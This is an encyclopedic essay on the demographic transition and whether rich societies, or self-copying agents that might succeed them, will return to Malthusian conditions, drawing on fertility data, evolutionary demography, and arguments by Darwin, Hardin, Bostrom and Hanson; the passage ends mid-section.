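# The demographic transition and the prediction of a Malthusian return

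## Malthusian conditions and how people left them

The demographic transition is the fall in death rates, and then in birth rates, that societies go through as they grow richer. On the usual account, people before the transition lived under Malthusian conditions, in which any rise in income above subsistence led to population growth that brought income per head back down. Much of the world has escaped these conditions over the last two centuries. Income per head has risen many times over, and families in the richest countries have shrunk to fewer than two children on average. Some economists and futurists predict an eventual Malthusian return, in which rich societies, or whatever succeeds them, multiply until each member again has only just enough to live on. Others deny that this must happen, and their main evidence is the demographic transition.

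The term "Malthusian" comes from Thomas Robert Malthus (1766–1834), an English clergyman and economist who published *An Essay on the Principle of Population* in 1798. Malthus argued that an unchecked population doubles at regular intervals, while the food supply grows at best by the same amount in each interval. He took the interval from the young United States, where he believed the population doubled every twenty-five years, or grew about 2.8 per cent a year. Limited land cannot support such growth for long, so something must hold the population down. Malthus called anything that lowers births, above all late marriage, a preventive check, and anything that raises deaths, such as hunger, disease and war, a positive check.

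### How extra output becomes extra people

Economists now put the argument in a form that Malthus did not use. Income per head is total output divided by the number of people, so

growth of income per head = growth of output − growth of population.

This is arithmetic, and it always holds for every society. Malthusian theory adds two claims about the world. First, population growth rises with income, because people with more to eat marry earlier, lose fewer children and live longer. Second, the amount of land is fixed, so each additional worker adds less to the harvest than the one before.

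Together, these claims mean that income per head settles at the level where births equal deaths. This level is called subsistence income, though it need not be near starvation. It is higher in societies where people marry late, because at any given income they have fewer births, and in societies with more disease, because at any given income they have more deaths. Malthusian reasoning therefore implies that plague makes the survivors richer and that better hygiene makes people poorer in the long run.

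In a hypothetical village, 1,000 people harvest 10,000 sacks of grain a year, or 10 sacks each, which is subsistence income. For each sack per person above that, the population grows by half a per cent a year. Output rises with the square root of the number of workers, so doubling the workers adds only 41 per cent to the harvest. A better plough then raises the harvest of the same 1,000 people to 12,000 sacks.

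| Time | People | Output (sacks) | Income per head (sacks) | Population growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the plough | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10.0 | 0 |
| Just after | 1,000 | 12,000 | 12.0 | 1.0% |
| 25 years | 1,195 | 13,115 | 11.0 | 0.5% |
| 50 years | 1,306 | 13,712 | 10.5 | 0.25% |
| 100 years | 1,401 | 14,203 | 10.1 | 0.07% |
| Long run | 1,440 | 14,400 | 10.0 | 0 |

At first the population grows by 1 per cent a year and output by half a per cent, so income per head falls by half a per cent a year. The fall slows as income nears 10 sacks and stops there. Because of the plough, the village now has 44 per cent more people, with the same income per head as before.

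Steady progress can hold income above subsistence by a constant margin, but it does not make living standards keep rising. If better methods raised the harvest of a given number of villagers by 0.1 per cent every year, the population would grow by 0.2 per cent a year and income would settle at 10.4 sacks, a little above subsistence. It would stay there for as long as methods kept improving at that rate.

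By the same arithmetic, a society could escape in two ways. If the villagers can multiply no faster than Malthus's 2.8 per cent a year, population growth can offset improvements of up to 1.4 per cent a year, and any faster improvement raises income per head indefinitely. A society could also escape if population growth stopped rising with income, because the people who produced a gain in output would then keep it.

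### How well the model fits the world before 1800

The classic test is the Black Death, which reached England in 1348 and killed between a third and a half of the population. Over the following century, while the population stayed low, the purchasing power of English labourers' wages roughly doubled. Wages fell again as the population recovered in the sixteenth century. In *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), the economic historian Gregory Clark made the bold general claim that the average person in the world of 1800 lived no better than the average person of the Stone Age.

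Quamrul Ashraf and Oded Galor tested the Malthusian idea across many societies in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (2011). They compared regions in the years 1, 1000 and 1500, using the date each had taken up farming as a proxy for its level of technology. As Malthusian theory predicts, regions with better land or an earlier start to farming had denser populations but not measurably higher income per head. The income data are weak, however. Ashraf and Galor relied on Angus Maddison's historical estimates, and for most of the world before 1500 Maddison had little evidence and often assumed an income near a fixed floor. The test may have found little variation in income partly because of that assumption.

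England, the best-documented case, fits the Malthusian model less well. Stephen Broadberry and colleagues estimated in *British Economic Growth, 1270–1870* (2015) that output per head more than doubled between the late thirteenth century and 1800, and later population growth did not cancel the gain that followed the plague. Esteban Nicolini found in *Was Malthus Right?* (2007) that English deaths stopped responding to wages during the seventeenth century and births before 1740, well ahead of the date textbooks give for the end of the Malthusian era. Lemin Wu argued on theoretical grounds in *If Not Malthusian, Then Why?* (2015) that the Malthusian mechanism alone does not explain why living standards stood still. People want cloth, spices and music as well as bread, and the first three do little to raise births, so progress in making them could have raised living standards for centuries without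 increasing the population.

Subsistence income also differed a good deal between societies. In *Demographic Transitions*, Fernández-Villaverde and Guner (2026) compared birth rates just before the modern decline. Countries where births began to fall between 1870 and 1930, many of them European, had 36 or 37 births a year per thousand people, while countries where the fall began after 1990 had 47. They attribute the low European figure to late marriage and the many people who never married, rather than to biology. This is an example of Malthus's preventive check, and it probably kept western Europeans some way above the poverty of other farming peoples.

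A looser version of the model survives these doubts. Before 1800, population growth absorbed most of the gains from better techniques, though slowly and incompletely, and no society's income per head rose decade after decade.

### The demographic transition

The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) describes the transition as a series of stages. At first, birth and death rates are both high and nearly equal, so the population hardly grows. Death rates then fall, especially among infants and children, while birth rates stay the same, and growth speeds up. Later, birth rates begin to fall too, but they still exceed death rates by a wide margin for a long time, so the population keeps growing quickly. Eventually the two rates meet again at a low level, and growth then stays close to zero or turns negative.

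Fernández-Villaverde and Guner dated these stages country by country by modelling the birth rate and the death rate each as a high plateau, a straight decline and a low plateau, and searching for the turning points that best fitted the records. The data cover 186 countries and more than 250 years.

By this method, the death rate in Great Britain began to fall in 1793, but the birth rate did not begin to fall until 1884. In the ninety-one years between, the death rate fell by about 0.1 per thousand people each year. By 1884 it was some nine per thousand lower, which by itself added almost a percentage point to yearly population growth. The census counted 10.5 million people in Great Britain in 1801 and 37 million in 1901. From 1884 the birth rate fell much faster than the death rate had, by about twenty per thousand in fifty-five years, and it levelled off in 1939.

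Britain left Malthusian conditions before its families shrank. Its population more than tripled in the nineteenth century, but people still grew richer because output grew even faster. The later fall in births removed the population pressure that output growth had been outpacing.

Later transitions have been faster. Countries where birth rates began to fall between 1870 and 1900 took about ninety years to complete the decline, while those that began between 1960 and 1990 and have finished took about thirty-five. Brazil's birth rate fell from 1956 to 2010 at more than one and a half times the British pace. Later transitions have also begun at lower incomes. Where death rates began to fall before 1870, average income per head was about $1,900 a year in 2011 dollars. Where they began to fall between 1960 and 1990, it was $984, since vaccines, sanitation and medical knowledge can come from abroad.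 The income level at which birth rates began to fall was steadier, with averages of roughly $1,800 to $2,900 until 1990, but the average was $1,371 for countries that started after 1990.

Income is a poor guide to when a country's births start to fall. Fernández-Villaverde and Guner tried to predict the year this would happen in each country. With income alone, their statistical model scored 0.079 on a measure of fit where 1 is perfect. Adding the number of countries where the fall had already begun raised the score to 0.360, and the strongest influence came from countries that were both nearby and close in language. This correlation cannot prove that small families spread by example, but it is hard to reconcile with any simple rule that ties births to income, whether Malthus's rule that more income means more children or its reverse. Economists have many explanations for why richer people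 have smaller families, most of them involving the cost of parents' time and of schooling. Whatever the reason, Malthus's mechanism stopped working once higher income no longer produced faster population growth. World population growth peaked at just over 2 per cent a year in the early 1960s and is now below 1 per cent.

### Fertility now, and the projected peak

Demographers usually measure childbearing by the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have over her lifetime at the current birth rates for each age. A population holds steady at replacement fertility, which is about 2.1 children per woman where few children die. Demographers long expected fertility to stop falling near that level. Nicholas Eberstadt and Patrick Norrick wrote in The Free Press in May 2026 that the profession simply assumed one region after another would settle at a little over two births per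 woman.

Most regions now have fertility below the replacement level of about 2.1 births per woman. The newest official estimates as of autumn 2026, from the UN Population Division's 2024 revision, put world fertility at 2.25 births per woman in 2024, down from 3.31 in 1990 and about five in the 1960s. The rate is about 4 in Africa, 2.1 in Oceania, 1.9 in Asia, 1.8 in Latin America and the Caribbean, 1.6 in Northern America and 1.4 in Europe. According to the United Nations' *World Fertility 2024* (2025), fertility is below 2.1 in 55 per cent of countries and areas, including India, China, the United States, Brazil and Russia. These places hold more than two thirds of the world's people. The rate is below one in China, South Korea, Singapore and Ukraine.

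Fertility has kept falling in countries already below replacement. Fernández-Villaverde and Guner report that between 2010 and 2023 it dropped from 1.69 to 1.00 in China, from 1.84 to 1.17 in Chile, from 1.86 to 1.28 in Finland and from 1.23 to 0.72 in South Korea. They also roughly estimate how far populations could shrink. If people live to 85 and the number of births each year stays constant, the population settles at 85 times annual births. By this calculation, South Korea would eventually lose 61 per cent of its people, Japan 49 per cent and China 47 per cent. This is not a forecast, because it ignores migration and holds births constant, but it gives a sense of how far below replacement these countries now are.

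The world's population will nevertheless grow for some time. The large generations of the recent past are still having children, and this momentum accounts for 79 per cent of the increase that the United Nations expects by 2054. In its central projection, the population rises from 8.2 billion in 2024 to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then falls to 10.2 billion by 2100. Fertility in the same projection falls to 2.1 births per woman in 2050 and 1.8 in 2100. The UN's demographers put the chance of a peak within this century at 80 per cent, up from around 30 per cent ten years earlier.

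These figures depend heavily on the UN's assumption that fertility will rebound slightly in countries where women now have fewer than two children. The usual argument for a rebound is that women are postponing births, which lowers the total fertility rate for a while even if every woman ends up with as many children as her mother. The rate should recover once the delay stops growing. Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, checked this against the number of children that successive generations of women had over their lifetimes. Where that number has fallen low, it has not come back up. They conclude that persistent low fertility is likely, though not certain.

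Several forecasters expect lower fertility than the UN does. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026) covers 130 countries and territories, of which 44 had fertility below 1.5 children per woman in 2023. In its central forecast, all 44 are still below 1.5 in 2038, compared with 35 in the UN's. According to BioEdge (2026), the Global Burden of Disease study, a large international collaboration on health statistics, projects that fertility will be below replacement in 155 of 204 countries and territories by 2050 and in 198 by 2100.

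The sharpest challenge comes from an August 2026 paper by Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, which argues that humanity is probably already below replacement (abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution, *The Economics of a Shrinking World*, 2026). Part of the argument is that a population needs more than 2.1 births per woman where more girls die young or parents abort female foetuses, and the world as a whole needs nearer 2.2. The other part is that births have fallen short of UN projections, by 9.3 per cent in 37 countries with recent figures (Aris, *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, 2026). Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick project that world population will peak at about 9 billion around 2056, some thirty years earlier and 1.3 billion lower than the UN projects.

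The United States Census Bureau, by contrast, projects 10.9 billion people in 2100, according to *Human Extinction* (2025), and starts from a slightly higher estimate of current fertility, 2.29 births per woman. Much of the disagreement is about Africa, where birth records are sparsest and recent surveys suggest that fertility in some countries may be lower than the official numbers. The UN has been revising its projections downwards, which is some reason to expect the population to peak before the mid-2080s. Even in the highest of these projections, fertility is below replacement by the end of the century, at 1.81.

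### Abolished or suspended

Malthus's mechanism works only where population grows with income and can grow faster than output. In nineteenth-century Britain, output grew faster than population. Since then, population growth has stopped rising with income almost everywhere, and in some of the richest countries the population has begun to fall.

People who think the Malthusian mechanism has been abolished base their argument on this last development. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick argue that nothing in an economy pushes fertility back up to 2.1 children per woman. If that is right, nothing pushes it higher still, to the point where population growth uses up every gain in output. On this view, Malthus described poor people without reliable contraception, and a society that has left that condition has no particular reason to return to it.

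People who predict a Malthusian return reply that some families and religious communities in rich countries still have many children, even though the average birth rate is low. If their children tend to do the same, through genes or upbringing, their share of the population grows with each generation and the average birth rate eventually rises. Official projections do not model this, and forecasts that do are higher. They also argue that fast economic growth only delays the return of Malthusian conditions, because no economy can grow at modern rates forever on finite resources.

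Both sides can accept every figure above. They disagree about whether low fertility is a lasting feature of rich populations or will end as the groups that are still growing become a larger share of the population. The long fall in British births ended in 1939, about three generations ago.

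## The case that rich agents need not multiply

People who deny that a Malthusian return is coming draw three conclusions from the demographic transition: that agents can be rich without wanting to multiply as fast as they can, that getting rich tends to make agents hold back, and that agents who hold back can do so indefinitely. Each conclusion needs its own support, because someone who predicts a Malthusian return can accept that rich people have stopped multiplying but deny that wealth was the cause or that their descendants will do the same.

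### A counterexample to a biological rule

The demographic transition, in which people grew richer and had fewer children, shows that living things do not always turn extra resources into extra offspring. Biologists have good reason to expect them to, because inherited traits that help their bearers leave more descendants become more common over generations. If this rule had no exceptions, any gain in wealth would last only until numbers rose again.

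Sear, Lawson and colleagues (2016) estimate in *Understanding variation in human fertility* that women could physically average at most about fifteen children. Married women among the Hutterites, a religious community in North America, averaged almost eleven in the early twentieth century. The average was 6.1 across seventy populations that did not deliberately limit births and 2.6 across seventy that did. China's rate of 1.0 in 2023 was far below any limit that biology or food could set. In 1986 Daniel Vining argued that facts like these contradict evolutionary accounts of human behaviour. His challenge, as Cully and Shenk (2024) summarise it in *Ecological Evolutionary Demography*, was that people chose to have fewer children just as their resources grew, and that the rich and high-ranking often cut back more than the poor.

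How far people chose to have so few children is less clear than Vining's argument suggests. Women in low-fertility countries tend to say they want more children than they end up having, and close to half of all pregnancies in Europe and the United States are unplanned. Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues (2002), in *Evolutionary Approach to Below Replacement Fertility*, argue that many educated people fall short by accident, because they put off having children until age has made it harder. Childlessness among Japanese men also rose, from 14.3 per cent of those born in 1943–47 to 39.9 per cent of those born in 1971–75 (*Salaries, degrees, and babies*). But Kaplan and colleagues also find that the number of children people aim for has settled at about two, so bad luck and bad timing may explain why a couple has one child instead of two, but not why it has two instead of eleven.

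### Whether small families leave more descendants later

The biological rule could still hold, because people with few children can have many descendants. Mace, in *When not to have another baby*, points out that a "Darwinian demon" that bred at the maximum rate would not succeed in the real world. A couple with eight hungry children who raise one child each has eight grandchildren, while a couple with three well-fed children who raise four each has twelve. If small modern families work like this, rich people are still multiplying as fast as they can when measured over a longer period, and the transition is not a counterexample to the rule.

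Something like this happened before the transition, though not everywhere. Galor and Klemp (2019), in *Human Genealogy Reveals a Selective Advantage to Moderate Fecundity*, reconstructed the family trees of nearly half a million people in Quebec between 1608 and 1800. Couples with a high biological capacity for childbearing had more children, but those with a moderate capacity had the most descendants after several generations. Even so, the capacity that produced the most descendants was above what was typical in the population. Gillespie, Russell and Lummaa (2008), in *When fecundity does not equal fitness*, followed three generations of Finns in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Each extra birth added fewer grandchildren than the last in landless families, but not in families that owned land. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder (2016), in *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human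 fertility variation*, reviewed the wider evidence from societies before the transition. They found that large families often reduced children's survival, but rarely so much that parents would have raised more survivors by having fewer births.

Evidence from rich societies is stronger against the long-game reading, in which having fewer children leads to more descendants later. *An Evolutionary and Ecological Analysis of Human Fertility* (Kaplan and Lancaster, 2003) describes a study of men in Albuquerque, New Mexico. The men with the most children, more than twelve, also had the most grandchildren, yet the most common number of children was two. Sons and daughters from large families earned less but had just as many children themselves. The researchers recruited the men opportunistically, so the sample may not be representative.

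A Swedish study avoids that weakness. In *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012) started with 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital between 1915 and 1929 and traced their registered descendants through 2009. They knew the size of the family each person grew up in and the occupation of the head of the household. National registers supplied school marks, university entry, income, marriages and births for the later generations.

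People from families of one or two children had school marks a third of a standard deviation higher than people from families of seven or more, and they were more likely to reach university and had higher incomes. The advantage of growing up in a small family was largest where the parents were already well off, and it shrank with each generation. The size of the original family accounted for 2.0 per cent of the variation in education among the children, 1.1 per cent among the grandchildren and 0.3 per cent among the great-grandchildren.

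Small families did not pay off in descendants. Goodman and colleagues gave each member of the cohort a score for long-term success:

score = sum, over all living descendants, of (share of genes in common × expected number of further children).

The share is a half for a child, a quarter for a grandchild, an eighth for a great-grandchild and so on, and the expected number comes from Swedish birth and death rates in 2009. A woman whose living descendants are a daughter past childbearing and two granddaughters who can each expect 1.8 children scores 2 × ¼ × 1.8 = 0.9. The score rose with the number of children in almost a straight line across the whole range, for people from richer and poorer homes alike. If restraint increased long-run reproduction, the score would have peaked at a moderate family size and then fallen. Members of the cohort had 1.7 children on average, far fewer than the number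 that would have given the highest score.

The score assumes that every living descendant will have children at the national rate, so it could miss a late advantage for small families. A plain count of grandchildren doesn't rely on this assumption, and it gave the same straight line. People who have many children may also differ from others in health or in how much they like family life, and a study of this kind cannot fully separate those differences from the effect of family size. The result comes from one town and its surroundings, though it agrees with the American data.

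Small families might still help a family line last if the status they bring protects it from the rare famine or epidemic that wipes out its poorer neighbours. Sweden had no famine and no war on its soil in these years, so the data cannot rule this out. But the advantage has almost gone by the great-grandchildren's generation, so it would protect a family only if disaster came soon, and having few descendants is itself a danger. Of 5,850 people born in northern Sweden between 1885 and 1899, 48 per cent had no living great-grandchildren by 2007, and this was most likely for those who had few children (Kolk and Skirbekk, 2022).

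Restraint in modern families is therefore probably real, and it shows that rich agents need not multiply. People with enough resources to raise many children have few, and as far as anyone can measure, they end up with fewer descendants as a result.

### Why births fell

Whether wealth causes restraint depends on why people came to want small families. The main explanations all fit the broad history of the transition, but they make different predictions about what other rich agents would do.

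Many economists and anthropologists start from the cost of each child. In the anthropologist Hillard Kaplan's version, the number of children equals the income parents devote to them divided by what they spend on each one. A family that spends 60 units at 10 per child has six children. If its income quadruples while spending per child rises twelvefold, it has two. Spending rises this fast when extra investment keeps increasing what a child will earn as an adult. Among hunter-gatherers, extra food and training soon add little to a child's adult productivity, whereas in a modern economy schooling goes on raising earnings for many years. Kaplan and Lancaster report that in 1958 American men who had been to graduate school earned 2.3 times as much as those with only elementary schooling, and that by 1990 the ratio had passed 3.5. Falling child mortality strengthens the effect, because a child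 who is more likely to survive is more likely to need support at every age.

In Kaplan's theory, people evolved to keep investing in a child until the returns diminish. This tendency used to produce the most descendants but no longer does. Competition for status strengthens it, because there is always somebody to outrank and so no amount of spending is enough for every child. The theory implies that rich agents will have few successors when each one can make good use of ever more investment, but it gives them no reason to do so if a modest investment makes a successor as capable as it will ever be.

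Lower child mortality may also reduce births simply because parents feel safe with fewer children. Liu, Rotkirch and Lummaa (2012), in *Maternal Risk of Breeding Failure Remained Low throughout the Demographic Transitions*, studied about 2,000 Finnish mothers whose first births fell between the 1880s and the 1970s. The risk of raising no child to adulthood stayed low throughout, and births declined as parents needed fewer of them to keep it low. If people mainly want to avoid ending up with no children, they will stop having more once they feel safe, however rich they become.

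Another explanation is that higher pay raises the earnings parents give up to raise a child. If a child takes 10,000 hours of a parent's time and the parent's pay rises from 5 to 20 an hour, the lost earnings rise from 50,000 to 200,000. Higher pay also makes the family richer, which encourages more children, but for women entering skilled work the lost earnings seem to have mattered more. People also moved away from their families for jobs, which left parents without the grandmothers, aunts and older cousins who had shared the childcare. In the United States in 1990, women aged 35 to 44 who had dropped out of high school had 2.77 children on average, against 1.43 for women with graduate degrees. Kaplan and Lancaster attribute nearly all of this gap to later marriage and later first births. If the explanation is right, agents who earn their living by the hour and must raise their own young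 should limit their births as pay rises, while an heir who lives on rents and can hire nurses should have more children as the rents grow.

Natural selection could get people to reproduce by giving them a desire for sex and an attachment to children once they arrive, without giving them a desire for as many descendants as possible. Kaplan and colleagues add that when all wealth was food, mothers in richer families were better fed and so conceived sooner, whereas money in a bank has no effect on ovulation. Reliable contraception now lets people satisfy the old desires without having many children. This cannot be the complete explanation for smaller families, because people have used some form of contraception and abortion throughout recorded history, and British births finished their long fall about two decades before the contraceptive pill. Contraception explains how people could have small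 families more easily than why they wanted them. Still, the argument implies that any agent whose replication is a by-product of some other desire may stop replicating once it can satisfy that desire directly.

The last explanation is that small families spread by imitation. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who study how culture evolves, proposed that people copy those with high status. Once education and careers became the route to status, and people with few children did better at both, others copied their small families too, including some who gained nothing by it. Sear and colleagues note that researchers tested this idea little in its early years. It fits Fernández-Villaverde and Guner's finding that births tend to start falling in a country after they have fallen in places nearby and similar in language. If imitation is the main cause, family size depends on whom people admire, so small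 families can spread from rich societies to poor ones, but rich societies can also return to larger families.

### Whether wealth is the cause

For most of the historical record, richer people had more children. According to *Socio-economic status is a social construct with heritable components and genetic consequences*, a collection of some 15,000 English men's wills from the sixteenth to the twentieth century shows that the wealthiest left nearly twice as many children as the poorest. The link weakened or reversed only with industrialisation, and it may not be negative everywhere even now. Kaplan and Lancaster found either no relation or a negative one in modern societies. But Sear and colleagues cite work by Gert Stulp and Louise Barrett which finds that wealth and fertility still mostly rise together when researchers follow the same people over time, more clearly for men than for women.

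Cully and Shenk explain how both patterns could be true. Wealthy people tend to live where schooling pays and children are expensive, so comparing all rich people with all poor people mixes the effects of wealth and of where they live. Among people who face the same costs, the richer ones may well have more children. A study they cite from Mongolia found that wealthier women had more children once the researchers separated town from countryside, while women's education sharply lowered the number.

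The case that wealth itself makes people have fewer children is therefore weak. Money alone seems to make large families easier. Births fell because people got rich in a particular way, through schooling, wages and women's paid work, in a society that admired these things. Since the modern transition always took this form, we cannot tell from the data what wealth from another source would do to a whole population. Countries where births began to fall after 1990 had lower incomes at that point than countries where the fall began earlier, which also suggests that something other than wealth can be enough to lower births.

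### Whether restraint can last

Low fertility has lasted for several generations. In the Swedish data, the parents had 3.2 children on average, the cohort had 1.7 and the next generation 1.8, although income and education rose throughout. Geruso and Spears found no country in which the lifetime number of children had fallen low and then recovered. Custom has held births down for even longer, although the earlier societies were mostly poor. Sear and colleagues note that in parts of western Europe a quarter of women have no children, a pattern that goes back at least two centuries.

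A few generations is a short time for selection to act, and the Swedish finding that small families produce fewer descendants makes it harder to argue that restraint will last. The same finding makes the transition a true counterexample, because if small families had produced more descendants, restraint would have been stable but would also have been a way of multiplying. Critics can still reply that low fertility is a temporary lag until the descendants of larger families predominate.

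Some writers think that having fewer descendants harms no one. When evolutionary demographers call modern fertility "maladaptive", they mean only that it reduces the number of descendants, not that it harms the people concerned. The psychologist Keith Stanovich built his argument in *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004) on this distinction. He adopted the biologist Richard Dawkins's idea that bodies are vehicles for copying genes. In simple animals, Stanovich argued, genes fix behaviour in detail, but in humans they could not provide for every situation, so selection produced general desires and a flexible intelligence to pursue them. This intelligence can serve a person's good even when that reduces the spread of their genes, and contraception is the clearest example. Stanovich thought people should put their own good first in such cases, since genes have no welfare to respect.

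Stanovich's argument is about what people have reason to want, and it gives some support to the expectation that restraint will last. On his view, people can understand that their genes "lose" when they have small families and still see no reason to change. But he also warned that ideas can spread because they are good at spreading, whether or not they help the people who hold them, and a fashion for small families could be one of these. Someone who has thought carefully about it can also want eight children, so his argument shows only that restraint can survive reflection.

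### Agents with no childhood, body or mate

Most of these explanations depend on facts about human beings that other rich agents might not share. An agent that started out skilled and could copy itself would have no children to educate. Kaplan's theory would then apply only if spending more on each copy kept yielding returns, or if copies competed for rank. The cost of parents' time would vanish, along with the delays of finding a partner and the decline of fertility with age, which Kaplan and colleagues see as a major reason why educated people have fewer children than they want.

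Contraception lets people have sex without having children, and a similar separation could occur in agents that do not reproduce sexually. If a process shaped an agent to seek something that used to accompany replication, the agent might pursue that thing without replicating. But an agent that wanted copies of itself for their own sake would gain nothing from the separation, and where agents can be copied, selection or a designer could produce such an agent directly.

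The imitation explanation depends least on specifically human features. Any agents that learn their aims from one another could pass on a norm of restraint, but they could also pass on a norm of growth. The explanation gives no reason to expect one over the other unless something makes restrained agents more admired. The motive that Liu and colleagues inferred from the Finnish mothers may also apply to these agents. An agent that wanted only to be sure of leaving some successor could stop after making a few copies in safe places, however much it owned.

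## The case that selection brings Malthusian conditions back

People who predict a Malthusian return can accept that rich people have small families and fewer descendants. They argue that small families will therefore become rare, because later generations will descend mostly from parents who had many children and will tend to take after them. This is selection, a change in the make-up of a population that happens because some inherited types leave more successors than others.

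### How a wish for children could spread

The physicist Charles Galton Darwin, a grandson of the naturalist, argued in *The Next Million Years* (1952) that selection would bring Malthusian conditions back. He chose a million years because he thought a species usually lasts about that long before it turns into another. According to Time's review, *Million-Year Prophecy*, he expected people to keep multiplying, whatever science, government or religion did, until starvation stopped them.

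Darwin defended the argument in *Comments on General Osborn's Address* (1953) against Frederick Osborn, an American population reformer who had criticised the book. He accepted that contraception lets people satisfy sexual desire without having children, and that many people are content with one or two.

Some people, however, want children before they have any, and some want them much more than others. Once everyone can choose how many children to have, those who want them most will have the most, and if their children take after them, the wish will become more common and stronger with each generation. Darwin thought this would take thousands of years and that hardly anyone would notice it. He compared the process to the way mate preferences gave birds their bright plumage. He expected the new instinct to take the form "It is time for me to have another child" rather than a feeling that two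 are not enough. Someone who feels that two are not enough may stop at three, but someone with the new instinct would keep wanting another child, however many they already had.

He also described a quicker route, through belief. In 1953, before the contraceptive pill existed, Darwin asked his readers to imagine one that was cheap and available to everybody. People who refused it would tend to have larger families. A religion that forbade it would therefore grow, since most children adopt their parents' creed. Darwin answered the objection that children from small families get a better start in life by arguing that in good times nearly all the children of large families survive too, and that in times of disorder the larger group has the advantage of numbers. The Swedish data support his claim about good times, since children from small families did better at school but had fewer descendants.

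Darwin's account of his own time has held up less well. He wrote that almost every country outside France and the United States responded to prosperity with a "positively menacing" increase in population, but birth rates have since fallen nearly everywhere. He considered a single century unimportant, though, and called his argument "thermodynamic", meaning that it rested on general principle and not on recent experience. The argument is therefore hard to refute, but recent experience can't support it either. He accepted that it would fail if contraception turned out not to limit families, as the American baby boom seemed to suggest at the time, because selection would then have nothing to correct. The fall in births since then makes that possibility much less likely than it looked in 1953.

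Darwin doubted that the instinct would ever become as strong as sexual desire, because a much smaller change would be enough to maintain the human race. But his own reasoning does not support this limit. Even when the average couple has just enough children to replace itself, couples with a slightly stronger wish for children leave more descendants than others. That stronger wish would stop spreading only when the extra children no longer survived or no longer had children of their own.

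Some of Darwin's other beliefs have held up less well. He published his reply in the *Eugenics Review*, and The Spectator's *A Depressing World* (1952) reports his view that in civilised societies the most socially useful families have the fewest children. The argument about the wish for children does not depend on that view.

### Conscience in a shared pasture

The American ecologist Garrett Hardin brought Darwin's idea to a much larger audience in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968). The essay is famous for its example of a pasture open to all. If twenty herdsmen share the pasture, one who adds an animal gets its whole value but bears only a twentieth of the damage from overgrazing. Each herdsman therefore keeps adding animals until the pasture fails.

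Hardin applied this to families. He argued that if the children of improvident parents starved, large families would be nobody else's concern, because parents who had too many children would leave fewer descendants. He cited the ornithologist David Lack, who found that this kind of feedback limits how many offspring birds have. In Hardin's argument, a welfare state removes the feedback by sharing the cost of children among everyone.

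Many people hoped to solve the problem by asking parents to be responsible. Hardin replied, under the heading "Conscience Is Self-Eliminating", that some people respond to such an appeal more than others, and those who ignore it have more children. Suppose half of a population averages two children and the other half three, and the children take after their parents. The larger families supply 60 per cent of the next generation and 98 per cent of the tenth. Hardin quoted a talk that Darwin gave for the centenary of his grandfather's *On the Origin of Species*, in which Darwin imagined a variety of human being called *Homo contracipiens* dying out and *Homo progenitivus* replacing it, perhaps after hundreds of generations.

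Hardin wrote that the attitude had to be hereditary, but "only in the most general formal sense", so it made no difference whether parents passed it on through genes or upbringing. Anyone who denied that upbringing could do this, he added, would have to explain the point of education. He also argued that whenever a society relies on conscience to protect something people share, those who hold back lose ground to those who do not.

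Hardin's pasture argument has fared worse than his argument about conscience. The pasture argument implies that people who share the cost of children will have too many of them. As evidence that no society had solved this problem, Hardin noted that no prosperous population had kept its growth at zero for any length of time. Fertility in rich welfare states has since fallen well below replacement, so sharing the cost has not been enough to make people have large families. The argument about conscience assumes only that some people will want many children and that their descendants will too.

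### Wants that have not caught up

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that humans are in an evolutionary disequilibrium, meaning that their desires have not adapted to present conditions. For example, a man who wanted as many descendants as possible would give all the sperm he could to sperm banks, but hardly any man does this. If technology and social organisation stayed as they are, Bostrom argues, people would probably evolve a direct desire for descendants or a strong dislike of birth control. Culture might produce the same change sooner by spreading beliefs that favour large families.

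In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), Bostrom added long education to the list of things that people might evolve to avoid. He concluded that if present conditions were frozen, "Malthus would eventually be vindicated." He wrote that this had not happened yet because the world economy had grown by about 3 per cent a year over three decades, while population was growing at just over 1 per cent.

His evidence that selection is already happening is modest. He cites research on twins that found some genetic influence on how many children people have. The same research found that Roman Catholic women had about 20 per cent higher reproductive success than women of other religions, and that women with university degrees had 35 per cent lower success than women with less than seven years of schooling. These figures show that family size differs between groups, but not that the differences last, because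 the daughters of women with little schooling may go to university.

Bostrom thinks the slowness of human reproduction also slows a return to Malthusian conditions. A couple can have about one child a year, and a child takes about fifteen years to mature. Agents that could copy themselves, such as emulations (working computer models of particular human brains), would not have this delay.

He argues against the belief that we can rely on evolution to improve things, but he does not claim that a Malthusian return will happen. He worries more that competition might eliminate love, play, art or even consciousness, if agents without them turned out to be more efficient.

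The economist Robin Hanson is more confident. *This is the Dream Time* (2009) describes the present as a brief period in which people can hold false beliefs and unadaptive values without suffering much for it. A poor farmer who is wrong about crops or medicine may lose his children, but a rich family can be wrong about a great deal and still live long and comfortably. Hanson thinks our descendants will be most puzzled by how little we used our wealth to have children. In a 2016 book about a future economy of brain emulations, he calls the low fertility of rich countries perhaps the most dramatic sign that modern behaviour is biologically maladaptive. Wealth protects people with low fertility from hardship, but they still leave fewer descendants than they otherwise would.

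In a 2021 essay, Hanson suggested that the mistake occurs because people evolved to judge their rank by their absolute wealth, which worked well when most societies were about equally poor. On this theory, modern people feel like aristocrats, so they put off having children to pursue education and accomplishments, as someone with a real chance of becoming a king or queen might sensibly have done. The theory predicts that more wealth means fewer children, which fits the broad history of the transition but not the evidence that, among people facing similar costs, richer people often have more children. Hanson's larger argument doesn't depend on this theory, because selection would work against low fertility whatever its cause.

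### Why output cannot stay ahead for ever

Larger families alone would not make people poor, as nineteenth-century Britain showed. To predict a Malthusian return, one must also show that output cannot keep growing faster than population.

Hanson supposes that output doubles only once a century, which is growth of about 0.7 per cent a year and slow by modern standards. Over a million years, or 10,000 centuries, output would grow by a factor of 2 to the power of 10,000, which is about 10 to the power of 3000. By comparison, our galaxy contains about 10 to the power of 70 atoms.

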